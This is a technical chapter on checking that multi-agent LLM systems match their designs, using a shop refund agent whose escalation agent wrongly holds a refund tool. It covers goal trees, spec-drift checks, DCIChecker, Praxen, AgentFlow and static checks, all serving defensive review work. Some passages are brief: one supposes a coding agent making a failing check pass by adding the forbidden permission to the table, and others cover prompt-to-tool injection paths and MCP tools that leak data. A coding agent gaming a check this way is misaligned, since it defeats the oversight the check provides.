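In *From SMART to Agent Systems Development*, Ashri, Luck and d'Inverno (2004) show how much a line like this depends on other components. They rebuilt AgentSpeak(L) from separate components, including stores for beliefs, plans and intentions, a selector for plans and another for intentions. They also added two components that are not part of the language. One turns sensor information into beliefs, and the other turns the agent's chosen actions into commands for the outside equipment. In the shop's agent, the component that produces beliefs would determine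 whether a courier's scan counts as "received", and changing that rule would not change the plan.

*Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees* (Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini, 2008) argues that complete proofs about AgentSpeak programs are impossible because an important part of the agent's behaviour lies outside the language. That seems right for a proof about the plans alone, but a proof could cover more if it included a model of the interpreter and stated what each action does.

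### Generating code from a tree of goals

Mermet and colleagues propose proving the design first and then generating the program from it. Their designs are trees. Each node is a goal with a satisfaction condition, and an operator specifies how the agent carries out the goals below it. The SeqAnd operator, for example, runs two subgoals in order and requires both to succeed. The leaves are actions, and the designer gives each one a precondition, a postcondition and a "guaranteed property on failure", which holds if the action fails.

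For the shop, the main goal could be "order refunded", with SeqAnd joining two children. The left child, Ready, has the satisfaction condition *received* ∧ *confirmed*. The right child is the Refund action, which has the same condition as its precondition. The method then produces proof obligations, logical statements that someone must prove before relying on the design. One obligation for the Refund action is

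*i* ∧ *c* ⊨ *received* ∧ *confirmed*.

Here *i* contains the invariants, *c* (the context) contains what is known to hold when the action starts, and ⊨ means "implies". Even though Ready has just succeeded, whether the obligation can be proved depends on how the designer has modelled the confirmation. Something may change between the end of one subgoal and the start of the next, so the proof rules keep only what Ready established about the agent's internal variables, which only the agent can change. If the confirmation is modelled as a fact about the environment, because a customer can withdraw it at any time, it is not kept in *c* and the proof fails.

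The designer can either store the confirmation in an internal variable or replace SeqAnd with an operator that locks the confirmation between the two subgoals. With the variable, the proof succeeds, but it covers the agent's record rather than what the customer now wants. With the lock, a withdrawal has to wait. Because the original proof fails, the shop has to choose before any code exists.

Once the tree is complete, a set of translation patterns turns it into a behaviour automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that starts actions and reacts to their results. The automaton for the shop's tree would run Ready and then, if Ready succeeds, Refund. If either fails, it tests whether the order has been refunded before it reports failure, because another agent may have refunded it in the meantime. Mermet and colleagues prove that the automaton executes the behaviour that the tree describes.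 This holds even if nobody has proved the obligations, so developers can also generate the automaton first and model-check it.

This route would probably have prevented the Escalate fault. The automaton can perform an action only if some leaf of the tree contains it, so a refund tool copied into the escalation agent's list would never run. If that agent's tree did contain a refund, another obligation would fail, because every action must preserve the invariants, including the rule that refunded orders are received and confirmed.

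The programmer still writes the code for each action, and the proofs assume that this code does what its pre- and postconditions state. They also assume that agents never get stuck waiting for each other's locks. The automata don't specify how the agent waits for messages or locks a variable. If the agent pursues a goal in a loop, the designer has to show that the loop ends by finding a quantity that shrinks with every repetition. In 2008 the group had an editor and a code generator for these trees but had yet to automate the generation of proof obligations.

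ASEME, a methodology for developing agents, generates code from statecharts instead. A statechart is a diagram of states and transitions in which states can contain other states and more than one can be active at once. The shop's table of steps is close to a statechart. A faithful generator would produce no transition from Escalate to Refund, because the diagram has none. Each step's behavior would still depend on the code behind it.

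### Generating an agent with a language model

A language model can also produce both the detailed design and the code. In Xu and Tai's *Meta-Agent* (2026), the user describes a task in ordinary language. The system extracts the goal and the constraints, and a planner divides the task among several agents and specifies each agent's inputs, outputs, tools and verification criteria. A research stage searches the web for documentation the agents may need, and a code generator then writes a module for each agent. In one example, the system built a group of four agents to complete Python functions, and the stages before code generation took 794 seconds.

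Each module then goes through up to three verification passes. A static check establishes that the code is well formed, has the required interface and can start. A verifier model then simulates the module's behaviour on representative inputs and compares the outputs with the specification. If the module fails, the verifier assigns one of three failure types, and each type sends the work back to a different stage:

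| Failure type | What went wrong | What the system repeats |
|---|---|---|
| spec_adherence | The code doesn't follow its specification | Code generation, with the verifier's feedback |
| grounding | External knowledge is missing or wrong | The research stage |
| contract | The planned inputs and outputs don't work | The planning |

Xu and Tai include one example of a failed pass. The agent was supposed to turn a function's description into structured fields, such as parameters and edge cases, but its code passed on the model's raw text. The agent also had a web search tool that it never used. The verifier classified the failure as spec_adherence, so the system generated the code again.

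The planner, also a language model, writes the criteria, and the verifier can only be as strict as they are. If the planner omitted "the escalation agent must never pay" when turning the shop's description into criteria, a module with the refund tool could pass both checks. The behavioural check is also weaker evidence than running the code, because a model only predicts what the code would do. For a safety rule, the shop would do better to write the criteria itself and let the system generate the rest.

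Xu and Tai's results show that verification helps the system solve tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, Meta-Agent averaged 82.7 on six benchmarks of coding, mathematics and reading, against 80.3 for AFlow, the best earlier system in the comparison. On one reading benchmark, removing verification lowered the score from 82.7 to 75.6, the largest loss from removing any component. The scores come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance. They also measure correct answers, and an agent can give a correct answer even when its code departs from its specification.

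Meta-Agent also checks each agent's output during execution and rebuilds part of the group if it concludes that the task was divided wrongly, so the design can change during a run. A reviewer who approved the original plan would need a record of each later version, because the approved agents may have been replaced.

### A loss of meaning with two plans

Suppose the design says: "Check the warehouse record. If that fails, hand the case to a person." A programmer writes two plans for the goal of settling an order:

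```
+!settle(Order) : true <- check_warehouse(Order).
+!settle(Order) : true <- hand_over(Order).
```

The exclamation mark shows the trigger is a new goal, and the condition "true" means both plans always apply. Every phrase of the design has a counterpart in the code except "if that fails". The programmer may have expected the order of the lines to express it, but the interpreter determines whether it does. Suppose handing over always works, and checking the warehouse fails only when the warehouse system doesn't answer.

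| How the interpreter chooses | What it does after a failure | Warehouse answers | Warehouse doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan in the file | Tries the other plan | The refund process continues | A person takes over |
| First plan in the file | Drops the goal | The refund process continues | Nobody deals with the customer |
| At random | Tries the other plan | About half the cases go to a person needlessly | A person takes over |
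| At random | Drops the goal | About half the cases go to a person needlessly | In about half the cases, nobody deals with the customer |

Only the first row matches the design, and a test with a working warehouse can't distinguish it from the second. None of the four behaviours breaks the refund rule by itself, so checking that rule wouldn't reveal the difference either. But random choice would send many more cases to the escalation agent, which has the refund tool in the shop's code. The interpreter's choice would therefore make the Escalate fault more likely to cost money.

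The goal trees of Mermet and colleagues have separate operators for these meanings. With SeqOr, the agent tries the left child first and the right child only if the left one fails, as in the first row. With Or, it may start with either child and tries the other if that one fails. To choose between the two, a designer has to decide whether the order matters.

In dMARS, the programmer can write the missing phrase into the plans. When the warehouse plan fails, one of its internal actions adds the belief "warehouse check failed", which triggers the handover plan. Only one plan now responds to the original goal, so the interpreter doesn't have to choose between plans, and handover after a failure no longer depends on the interpreter's general rule for failed goals.

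Trying another plan is harmless after an unanswered question to the warehouse, but not necessarily after a payment, which may have gone through even though the agent recorded a failure. If the refund tool times out after the money has gone, an interpreter that treats the timeout as a failure and tries another refund plan pays twice. In a goal tree, the designer would have to state what holds after a failed refund. "No money has moved" would be false here, and a proof that relied on it would be worthless. A safer design makes the refund goal "lazy", which in Mermet and colleagues' method means that the agent tests the satisfaction condition first and acts only if it is false. The test must use the payment provider's records, because the agent's own record may not yet contain the payment.

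### Defaults that nobody chose

Frameworks settle many such questions by default. In the component model of Ashri and colleagues, a component normally stores incoming messages and processes them when its turn comes, but a developer can make it process each message on arrival. If a customer withdraws a confirmation while the shop's agent is choosing a plan, the default setting could leave the withdrawal in the belief store's queue while the plan selector uses the old belief and starts the refund. Processing messages on arrival would update the belief at once, without any change to the plans.

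Ashri and colleagues explain why such differences are hard to see in a design. Several structures and behaviours can satisfy the same description of an agent's attributes, goals and capabilities. They call their own execution cycle for AgentSpeak(L) "only one of several possibilities". Their framework stores the order of execution and the links between components in a shell, so a checker can at least read them in one place. They report a working prototype but ask for more empirical analysis.

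For an LLM agent, a checker can ask the same questions about the harness. Does it repeat a tool call that timed out? How many steps can a run take, and what does the customer receive if the run reaches the limit? Does a handoff pass on the whole conversation or only a summary? If a configuration omits an agent's tool list, does the agent get no tools or all of them? The shop should write down every answer that affects the refund rule and set the value explicitly, because a framework update can change a default even when the shop's files stay the same.

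### One description for several frameworks

The Open Agent Specification of 2025 aims to provide a single description of an agent that several frameworks can run. Developers would not have to rewrite the agent for each framework, and a checker would have one document to compare with the design. Whether the agent behaves the same in each framework depends on how much of its intended behavior the description specifies.

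Suppose the shop's description lists the two agents, their tools, their prompts and the permitted steps. A translator can copy all of this exactly, including any mistakes. If the description gives the escalation agent the refund tool, the Escalate fault will appear in every framework's version. If the description doesn't specify timeouts, step limits or handoffs, each framework applies its own defaults, so two faithful translations can behave differently.

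Data can change meaning too. Ashri and colleagues mention a thermometer that reports in Celsius to a component that expects Fahrenheit, so the link between them has to convert the value. Similarly, a refund of 127 would be misinterpreted if one tool counted in pounds and another in pence. Both tools accept a whole number, so a type check would not catch the error.

The shop can test a move between frameworks by replaying the same model replies and tool results in both and comparing the traces. Because the replies are fixed, any difference comes from the frameworks or the translation. The replay should include a handoff, a tool that times out and a customer who withdraws a confirmation, since ordinary refunds may look the same in both frameworks. Similar benchmark scores would be weaker evidence that the two versions match, because they can complete the same number of tasks and still behave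 differently after a failure.

### Blocking changes that separate the design from the code

Later changes can make even a perfect translation incorrect. A developer may fix a bug in the code without touching the specification, or the shop may change its refund policy without updating the agent. If someone edits a generated automaton by hand, the proofs about the tree no longer apply to it, and the next generation run may erase the edit. Changing the tree and regenerating the code is safer. In Mermet and colleagues' method, changing the tree doesn't require redoing every proof, because the proof obligations for a goal involve only that goal and its immediate subgoals.

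For code that people write by hand, a project can refuse any change that makes the two sides disagree. The Spec Growth Engine of October 2026 blocks changes on this ground. A check of this kind needs facts that both sides state in comparable form, and tool permissions are a good example. For each agent, the check can compute

*extra* = tools in the code − tools in the specification.

For the escalation agent, this is {fetch order, notify a person, refund} − {fetch order, notify a person} = {refund}. The set isn't empty, so the check blocks the change. The reverse subtraction finds tools that are in the specification but not in the code. A program can compare steps, permitted transitions, argument names and numerical limits in the same way. It should read the configuration the agent actually runs with, because a default may add tools that don't appear in any source file.

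Such a comparison can detect that someone changed a prompt and require a person to look at the matching part of the specification. It can't establish whether the prompt makes the model wait for a clear confirmation, or whether "received" means that the goods are in the warehouse.

The check also passes when both sides contain the same mistake. A developer whose change fails can make the two sides match again by adding "refund" to the escalation agent's row in the permission table. A coding agent that has to make the check pass could easily do the same. The shop should require approval from someone responsible for refunds whenever a change touches the permission table or the refund rule, even if the change also updates the code.

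## Compare each tool's description with its code

A comparison of tool lists treats "refund" as the same tool on both lists, whatever its function does. The language model in an LLM agent also chooses a tool without seeing its code, using only the tool's name, arguments and description in ordinary language. Suppose the description of the shop's refund tool is "Refunds an order after checking that the goods are back and the customer has confirmed", but the function only sends the money. The model may then call the tool too early, because according to the description the tool makes the checks itself.

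Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools that other people have written. A program called an MCP server provides the tools, and the agent's software passes their names, arguments and descriptions to the model. The protocol has no built-in way to check that a tool's description matches its code.

### Functions and effects

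Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give a formal definition of the mismatch. They treat a tool as a pair *T* = (*D*, *C*), where *D* is everything the model can see about the tool and *C* is its code. Φ stands for the tool's functionality and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. Then

DCI(*T*) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim),

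where "claim" marks what the description conveys, "act" marks what the code does, ∨ means "or", and ⊈ means "does not lie within". A tool is inconsistent if the described and actual functions differ in either direction, or if the code has an effect that the description leaves out. A warning about an effect that never occurs doesn't count.

Shi and colleagues, who work at Fudan University, divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them with a tool that searches files:

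| Subtype | Concerns | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | Function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | Function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | Function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
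| Resource overconsumption | Effects | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk before searching |
| State mutation | Effects | Search local files by name | Gives every user full access to the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | Effects | Search local files by name | Searches, and uploads the query to a remote server |

The boundaries aren't sharp. A tool that secretly searches cloud storage has an undeclared function and also sends the query outside the machine. The formula doesn't settle such cases, because somebody has to decide which functions and effects a sentence conveys.

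### How DCIChecker works

Shi and colleagues built a program, DCIChecker, that makes this decision with a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5). It never runs the tool.

1. **Extract the description.** DCIChecker looks through a server's Python code for four common ways of registering a tool. Some developers write the description explicitly. Others leave the software kit to copy it from the docstring, the comment at the top of a function.
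2. **Gather the code.** Starting from the tool's main function, it follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to a depth of three. It leaves out routine utilities and makes a separate list of sensitive calls, such as network requests, with their arguments where the code fixes them.
3. **Ask in both directions.** A direct prompt asks the model whether the description and the code are consistent, and a reverse prompt asks whether they are inconsistent. Each answer includes a label (consistent, or one of the subtypes) and a reason.
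4. **Arbitrate.** If the labels differ, even if only in the subtype, a third prompt gives the model both reasons. It tells the model to examine the code and description independently first, and to ignore trivial differences.

The depth limit leaves out little of a typical project's own code, since 4.7% of the calls at the limit led to further functions in the same project. But 43.3% led to external libraries, whose code DCIChecker doesn't collect. If the shop's refund tool pays through such a library, the model has to judge the payment from the call's name and arguments.

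### How accurate its verdicts are

To test DCIChecker on real tools, Shi and colleagues drew 200 pairs of description and code that it had judged consistent and 200 that it had judged inconsistent. Two of them checked every pair independently, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. They found eight false alarms and five missed inconsistencies. Precision is the share of reported inconsistencies that are real, and recall is the share of real inconsistencies that the program reports:

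| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse prompt only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Every row used the same model, code and descriptions. When asked about consistency, the model missed more than half of the inconsistencies. When asked about inconsistency, it missed none but raised many more false alarms. The two prompts produced different verdicts on 38% of the pairs, so arbitration decided a large share of the final verdicts.

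The recall of 97.5% applies only to this sample, in which DCIChecker had flagged half the pairs. In the full collection it flagged 1,907 pairs and passed 15,123. If 2.5% of the passed pairs were inconsistent, as in the sample (5 of 200), it missed about 380 inconsistencies, and its recall over the full collection would be closer to 83%. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only five misses.

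The sample also favours DCIChecker in the comparison with other tools. Nearly all of its 197 real inconsistencies were included because DCIChecker had flagged them. DCIChecker found 192 of them, and the closest competitor, MCPDiff, which Shi and colleagues rebuilt from its published description, found 90. A fairer test used 280 inconsistent pairs that a language model and a human expert had made by altering consistent ones. DCIChecker found 263 of these and MCPDiff found 112. DCIChecker did worst on ambiguous descriptions, where it found 26 of 40.

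### Inconsistencies in published tools

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 public MCP servers written in Python, and it flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%) as inconsistent. However, 2,170 of the tools had no description. Among the tools with descriptions, the rate was 11.2%.

Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. Mismatched functions of all kinds made up 75.2% and undeclared effects 24.8%, counting each tool once under its main subtype. At least one inconsistent tool appeared on 35% of the servers, but 183 servers (8.3%) accounted for 60.3% of the cases. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two thirds of those tools shared the server's most common subtype of inconsistency. Shi and colleagues suggest that shared templates and habits spread the same mistake. A checker who finds one bad description should check the server's other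 tools next.

They also read through individual cases to see what could go wrong when an agent calls such a tool:

- A tool for submitting orders to a financial exchange had a description that mentioned a confirmation prompt requiring the user's approval. The code submitted the order directly.
- A tool for "safe" database queries ran any command it received and saved the changes.
- A tool for converting a local PDF file uploaded the file to an external service.
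- A tool for weather forecasts looked up exchange rates.
- A tool that was supposed only to echo a message added a secret key to its reply.

The missing confirmation is the same fault as in the shop's hypothetical refund tool. Shi and colleagues examined the tools' code but didn't run the tools against live systems, so the findings don't show that anyone lost money or data. The findings also don't show bad intent, because a description can be out of date.

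### How descriptions affect the choice of tool

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of defects, including some that don't involve a conflict with the code. It sorted problems on 10,831 servers, collected in March 2025, into 18 types. The most common was a tool name shared with other tools (7,894 cases), followed by confusing descriptions of the function (3,572), wrong meanings for parameters (3,449) and no description of the returned value (3,093). In 773 cases, the description left out side effects. GPT-4o-mini assigned these labels, and the paper reports no check of their accuracy. Given the effect of prompt wording, it seems best to treat the counts as a rough guide to which defects are common.

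Their experiments on tool selection are more informative. They collected ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions, rewrote the description of one server in each group, and gave GPT-4o-mini 1,000 requests. It chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Newer models may respond differently.

Another of their experiments compared accurate and less accurate descriptions of the same code, and the model chose the accurate ones more often (15.9% against 7.1%). The model couldn't see the code, so it couldn't check which description was accurate. The difference must have come from the wording, for example from clearer details about the parameters. A false description with equally clear details might be chosen just as often, so overclaiming is a particular concern.

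### Comparing the whole agent with a written remit

Comparing each tool's description with its code would not find the Escalate fault, because the refund tool could match its description exactly and still be in the wrong agent's list. To find the fault, a checker has to compare the agent's permissions with its job.

Praxen, a free tool that the security company Exabeam released in June 2026, makes this kind of comparison. Its user writes a policy document, called a remit, in ordinary language. The *Worker Remit* template has sections for the agent's mission, its allowed and forbidden tools, and the actions that need human approval. Each rule should be specific enough to check against code or logs. For example, a rule can require an alert for every reply to an address outside an approved list, but "Alert if something suspicious happens" is too vague.

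According to Praxen's *Specification*, the detection logic consists of prompts for a coding agent, Claude Code. The coding agent reads whatever the user can supply, such as source code, settings, memory files and logs, and gives each rule one of five statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The evidence supports the rule |
| Gap | The remit contains the rule, but nothing enforces it |
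| Partial | Enforcement is incomplete or possible to bypass |
| Vague policy | The rule is too imprecise to check |
| Enforcement not possible | The rule can't be enforced in the material examined |

Every finding has to cite evidence, such as a file and line. Ordinary scripts then turn the findings into a report.

Praxen's *FinBot Analysis Report* (2026) covers an agent that approves and pays invoices. The agent's remit requires fraud detection to run before any approval, a rule with the same form as the refund rule. Praxen found this rule only in the agent's prompt. The function that approves an invoice marks it as paid without any check, and the model can call that function without calling the fraud detector. Praxen also found a confidence threshold that users could set but no code read. Of the 20 rules, it classified 17 as gaps and three as partial.

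The FinBot example is a useful illustration but weak evidence that Praxen finds hidden faults, because FinBot's developers made it vulnerable on purpose. A comment beside one of the flaws even reads "MAJOR VULNERABILITY".

Praxen could find the Escalate fault if the shop's remit had separate rules for the two agents, which the template allows. A single list of allowed tools for the whole system would include the refund tool, so Praxen would miss the fault. It would probably also miss the fault if the remit were drafted from the code, because the remit would then describe the extra tool as intended. This is why Praxen uses the agent's documentation when it helps to draft a remit.

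### Exabeam's claims and the evidence

Exabeam (2026) presents Praxen as a way to find out, before deployment, whether an agent will do "its job, and only its job". The company also sells software that monitors agents after deployment, so it has a commercial interest in the approach. Its launch statement includes an endorsement from another company's chief executive but no measurements. In Help Net Security's *Praxen*, Steve Wilson, Exabeam's chief AI officer, describes the major findings as "highly stable" across repeated runs.

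The evidence for this is Exabeam's own regression suite, which runs Praxen on twelve agents and compares the results with earlier runs and with lists of expected findings. An agent's maturity score, on a scale from 0 to 5, typically varies by up to 0.3 to 0.5 between runs, and the number of findings at each severity level by two or three. One customer-service example scored from 0.6 to 1.8, depending on how much credit the model gave for safeguards in the underlying framework. The suite's notes on FinBot are also inconsistent. They give three to seven critical findings as the expected range, but describe fewer than six as a sign that something is broken.

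Praxen's total findings on the same eleven agents fell from 135 in version 0.7.4 to 109 in version 0.7.7. The newer version may raise fewer false alarms, merge related findings or miss more faults. To distinguish these explanations, independent reviewers would have to examine the agents and record which faults are real, as Shi and colleagues did for their 400 pairs.

### Variation and repeated errors

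Both DCIChecker and Praxen depend on a language model's reading of text and code, so their verdicts can vary or be wrong. For decisions that need a stable result, such as whether to release an agent, Praxen's *Understanding Run-to-Run Variability* recommends running the tool three times, taking the median score and combining the findings. This reduces random variation, but it can't correct an error that the model makes every time. DCIChecker's direct prompt missed more than half of the inconsistencies at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, so running it three times would probably have changed little. Adding a second prompt that asks the opposite question helped much more, but if both prompts lead to the same wrong label, DCIChecker accepts it without arbitration.

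Comments in the code can also cause errors. For example, a model might treat the comment "return already checked" above the call that pays a refund as evidence that the code checks the return, although the comment does nothing when the program runs. A checker can remove the comments, repeat the analysis and look closely at any verdict that changes.

### What a human reviewer should recheck

A reviewer should first check what the comparison covered, because a tool that the model never examined has no verdict. DCIChecker can miss tools that a developer registered in an unusual way. Praxen's results depend on the folders its user selects. For the coding agent Sweep, Praxen reports about four critical findings with the usual selection and seven or more when the user includes the code that receives outside requests. Praxen also samples large logs, according to Help Net Security, so the model may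 not read the part that contains a rare violation.

For any tool that moves money, deletes data or sends information elsewhere, the reviewer should read the code whatever the verdict. In the shop, the reviewer would follow the refund tool's code from its first line to the payment provider, including any library in between, and find where it checks the return and the confirmation. If the tool doesn't check them, the harness must do so before every call, since a sentence in a prompt doesn't count as a check.

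Reported faults need checking too. The reviewer should open the cited lines, confirm that the agent can reach them, and compare the quoted rule with the original remit. A finding that "no code enforces this rule" takes more work to check, because the rule could be enforced somewhere other than the cited lines. The reviewer has to find every place that can trigger the payment, which is easier with a graph of the whole agent.

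Once the reviewer has confirmed a mismatch, someone has to decide whether to correct the description or the code. Changing the refund tool's description to "Pays immediately, without any checks" should stop DCIChecker from reporting a mismatch, but the tool would still pay refunds for goods that customers haven't returned.

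## Recover the agent's decision structure from its source code

In ordinary software, a reviewer who wants to find every route to a payment can start from a call graph, which links each function to the functions it calls. An agent's call graph omits most of the routes that matter, because developers declare them to a framework (the library that runs the agent) instead of writing function calls.

### Connections without function calls

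With OpenAI's Agents SDK, one such framework, the shop's code might contain these lines:

```python
escalation_agent = Agent(
    name="Escalation agent",
    tools=[fetch_order, notify_person, refund],
)
main_agent = Agent(
    name="Main agent",
    tools=[fetch_order, check_return, ask_customer, guarded_refund],
    handoffs=[handoff(escalation_agent)],
)
```

Here guarded_refund checks the return and the confirmation before it calls refund. The code puts the escalation agent in a list but never calls it. The sample code in OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* does the same with a refund agent, to which a triage agent can pass a customer. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the framework presents each handoff to the model as another tool, with a name such as transfer_to_refund_agent. When the model calls that tool during a run, the framework switches agents. A call graph of the shop's files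 would contain the call from guarded_refund to refund, but no route from the main agent to the escalation agent's payment.

Shared memory and approvals cause the same difficulty, because they affect what agents can do but are not function calls. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, give the example of a research agent that can hand over to an operations agent, which can send email. A setting on the email tool requires approval for every message, and a session object lets the two agents share memory.

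### The agent dependency graph

AgentFlow, which Wang, Hou and colleagues published in July 2026, reads an agent's source code and builds an agent dependency graph. The graph has six kinds of node:

| Node | In the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Agent | The main agent and the escalation agent |
| Prompt | The instructions for each agent |
| Model | The language model behind each agent |
| Capability | The tools, including any from MCP servers |
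| Memory state | The stored conversation |
| Control policy | The check inside guarded_refund |

The graph also has three kinds of edges. Component edges connect an agent to its parts and have no direction. Control-flow edges run from an agent to whatever may act next. Data-flow edges show how information moves, for example from a prompt to an agent, from an agent into a tool's arguments, or through a memory that one agent writes and another reads.

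Each control-flow edge comes from a triple (*a*, *g*, *t*), where *a* is an agent, *t* is the tool or agent that may run next, and *g* is the control policy between them, or ⊥ if there is none.

To find these edges, AgentFlow looks for 143 constructs, such as handoff(...), from five frameworks. It then traces each name back to its definition, so it can find the refund tool even if a developer has put it in a variable called common_tools. It finds the edges within each agent before those between agents.

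For the shop, we can write the triples down by hand:

| From (*a*) | Policy (*g*) | To (*t*) | In the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | ⊥ | Fetch order | Yes |
| Main agent | ⊥ | Check return | Yes |
| Main agent | ⊥ | Ask customer | Yes |
| Main agent | Refund check | Refund | Yes |
| Main agent | ⊥ | Escalation agent | Yes |
| Escalation agent | ⊥ | Fetch order | Yes |
| Escalation agent | ⊥ | Notify a person | Yes |
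| Escalation agent | ⊥ | Refund | No |

The schema lists steps while the graph lists agents and tools, so the checker has to match the steps to the agents and tools. Escalate is the period when the escalation agent is in charge, and Refund is a call to the refund tool. The last row therefore represents the extra edge from Escalate to Refund.

Comparing the two tool lists also finds the extra tool, but the graph shows that a run can reach it from the main agent through the handoff without passing the refund check. A simple test is to delete the policy node and see whether the refund tool is still reachable from the main agent, which is true of the code but not the design. Agentproof, another tool from 2026, verifies such properties on workflow graphs.

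Part of the schema is missing from the graph. The model chooses the order in which the main agent uses its tools, so the graph has no edge for the step from ReturnReceived to Confirmed. Only the code of guarded_refund enforces that both come before a refund, and the checker still has to read that code.

### What an edge means

The graph is meant as an over-approximation, which includes every possible behaviour and perhaps some that never occur. The edge from the escalation agent to the refund tool means that the agent may issue a refund. The model might never do so, and the graph doesn't show how likely a refund is.

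If the graph includes every possible behaviour, a missing path is strong evidence that the agent can't take it, whatever the model outputs. AgentFlow fails to recover some real edges, though, so a path missing from its output is weaker evidence. A path that does appear still needs investigating, because the agent may be unable to take it. For example, another setting may switch the escalation agent off entirely.

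### How well AgentFlow works

Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub that use LangChain or LangGraph, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK, LlamaIndex or Semantic Kernel. LangChain and LangGraph, which they count as one framework, account for 3,823 of the projects. On a sample of 60 projects, they compared AgentFlow with two earlier tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, which mostly read the workflow from the code's syntax:

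| | AgentFlow | Agent-Wiz | Agentic Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects analysed | 59 | 60 | 31 |
| Agents found | 738 | 284 | 149 |
| Capabilities found | 314 | 35 | 54 |
| Control policies found | 60 | none | none |
| Control-flow edges | 639 | 185 | 352 |
| Data-flow edges | 1,222 | none | none |

These figures show that AgentFlow recovers more, but not how much of it is correct. Two of the researchers inspected the graphs for errors, but the paper gives no error rate for nodes or edges.

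The evidence on accuracy comes from a search for one kind of risk, in which text from a prompt can influence a call to a sensitive tool. AgentFlow reports each combination of prompt, agent and tool in which the prompt can reach the agent, the agent can reach the tool, and information from the agent can enter the tool's arguments. It reported 4,357 separate findings in 238 projects (4.4%), though the paper's abstract describes these as 238 risks. The most common consequence was sending something outside the system (129 projects).

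To check the findings, two researchers read the source code behind 100 of the reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but AgentFlow treated the tool as more dangerous than it was, for example when the tool could only read from a database. The researchers also read the code of 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The causes included tools attached at runtime and homemade wrappers around commands. The paper doesn't say how many agents had privileged tools but no report, so the overall share of missed risks is unknown.

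This search would be a poor check of the refund rule because, as defined, it follows paths through control policies. It would report both the main agent's guarded refund and the escalation agent's unguarded one. The shop needs the test that deletes the policy node, but AgentFlow may not recognise a homemade check like guarded_refund as a policy.

### Agent bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program so its owner can, for instance, check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. An agent bill of materials also covers prompts, models, tools and memory. AgentFlow generates one from the component edges as a list of pairs, each containing an agent and something connected to it.

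An inventory that doesn't pair agents with tools would list the refund tool once, which looks correct because the shop does have a refund tool. With pairs, the list contains "escalation agent, refund", and a reviewer can compare that with the permission table. Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow and three existing generators, from Trusera, Drako and Cisco, on 100 projects. Trusera's produced the longest inventory (3,615 entries, against AgentFlow's 2,295), but only AgentFlow recorded which agent had which tool, listing 403 pairs.

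There is no settled format yet for listing an agent's components. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes including model weights, training data, initial memory and MCP servers, and notes that a version number can't fully describe a model's behaviour. As of April 2026, this proposal was neither a ratified standard nor a working tool. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses CycloneDX, an existing format for software inventories, to list an agent's skills (packages of reusable instructions and code). Each entry includes a content hash (a short code computed from the files that changes if they do), the declared permissions, the dependencies and any known vulnerabilities.

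Skills are hard to list completely because their dependencies may appear only in ordinary language, such as an instruction to use another skill. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that tools designed for software packages recover these dependencies poorly, and that skills which reuse other skills bring in hidden packages. It also found known malicious skills still in use as dependencies.

Even a complete inventory lists only what is available to the agent. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) therefore proposes keeping a separate record for each run, showing which skills the agent was offered, which it activated and which the system excluded. The shop will need both the inventory and the run record if it has to explain a wrong refund.

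### Three checks before a run

Barke and Murali propose three static checks, meaning checks that don't run the agent, and use a refund workflow to explain them.

A valid tool call must name a tool that exists and include the required arguments in the right format. A stricter check also limits the values, for example by requiring that the amount is above zero and no more than the order total. A checker can also classify each tool by whether it only reads data or can move money or delete data.

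Each argument in a tool call should have a traceable source. An order number, for example, should come from the customer, an earlier tool result or authorised memory, because a model can invent one that looks right. In the paper's example, a call that exchanges items must be traceable to an earlier call that fetched the order's details. This check can also find conflicts, such as a workflow that allows both a return and an exchange of the same item with no condition to decide between them.

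*Can the action happen too early?* For each step, the checker works out which facts the workflow has established by then. If several routes lead to a step, only the facts common to all of them count. In the shop's design, the single route to Refund establishes that the order exists, the goods are back and the customer has confirmed. In the code there is a second route, through Escalate, which establishes only that the order exists. The facts guaranteed at Refund are then

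{order exists, received, confirmed} ∩ {order exists} = {order exists}.

Two required facts are missing, so the checker raises a warning. Barke and Murali suggest doing this with abstract interpretation, which computes with sets of possible states instead of individual runs.

The Escalate fault would probably pass the other two checks, because the escalation agent can look up a real order and refund the exact price. But the third check requires both a graph of agents and tools and someone to state which fact each tool result establishes.

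### Loops without a limit

A graph can also show that an agent may never stop. Suppose the shop's agent queries the customer's bank for a payment status, gets an error, and tries again. Without a limit on retries, a single request could keep the agent running and the shop paying for model calls.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a detector for such loops. IAL-Scan turns the source code into a graph and looks for groups of steps that can lead back to themselves. It keeps the groups that make costly calls or add to the agent's stored data, then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A limit on an inner agent's turns, for example, doesn't stop an outer loop from starting that agent repeatedly.

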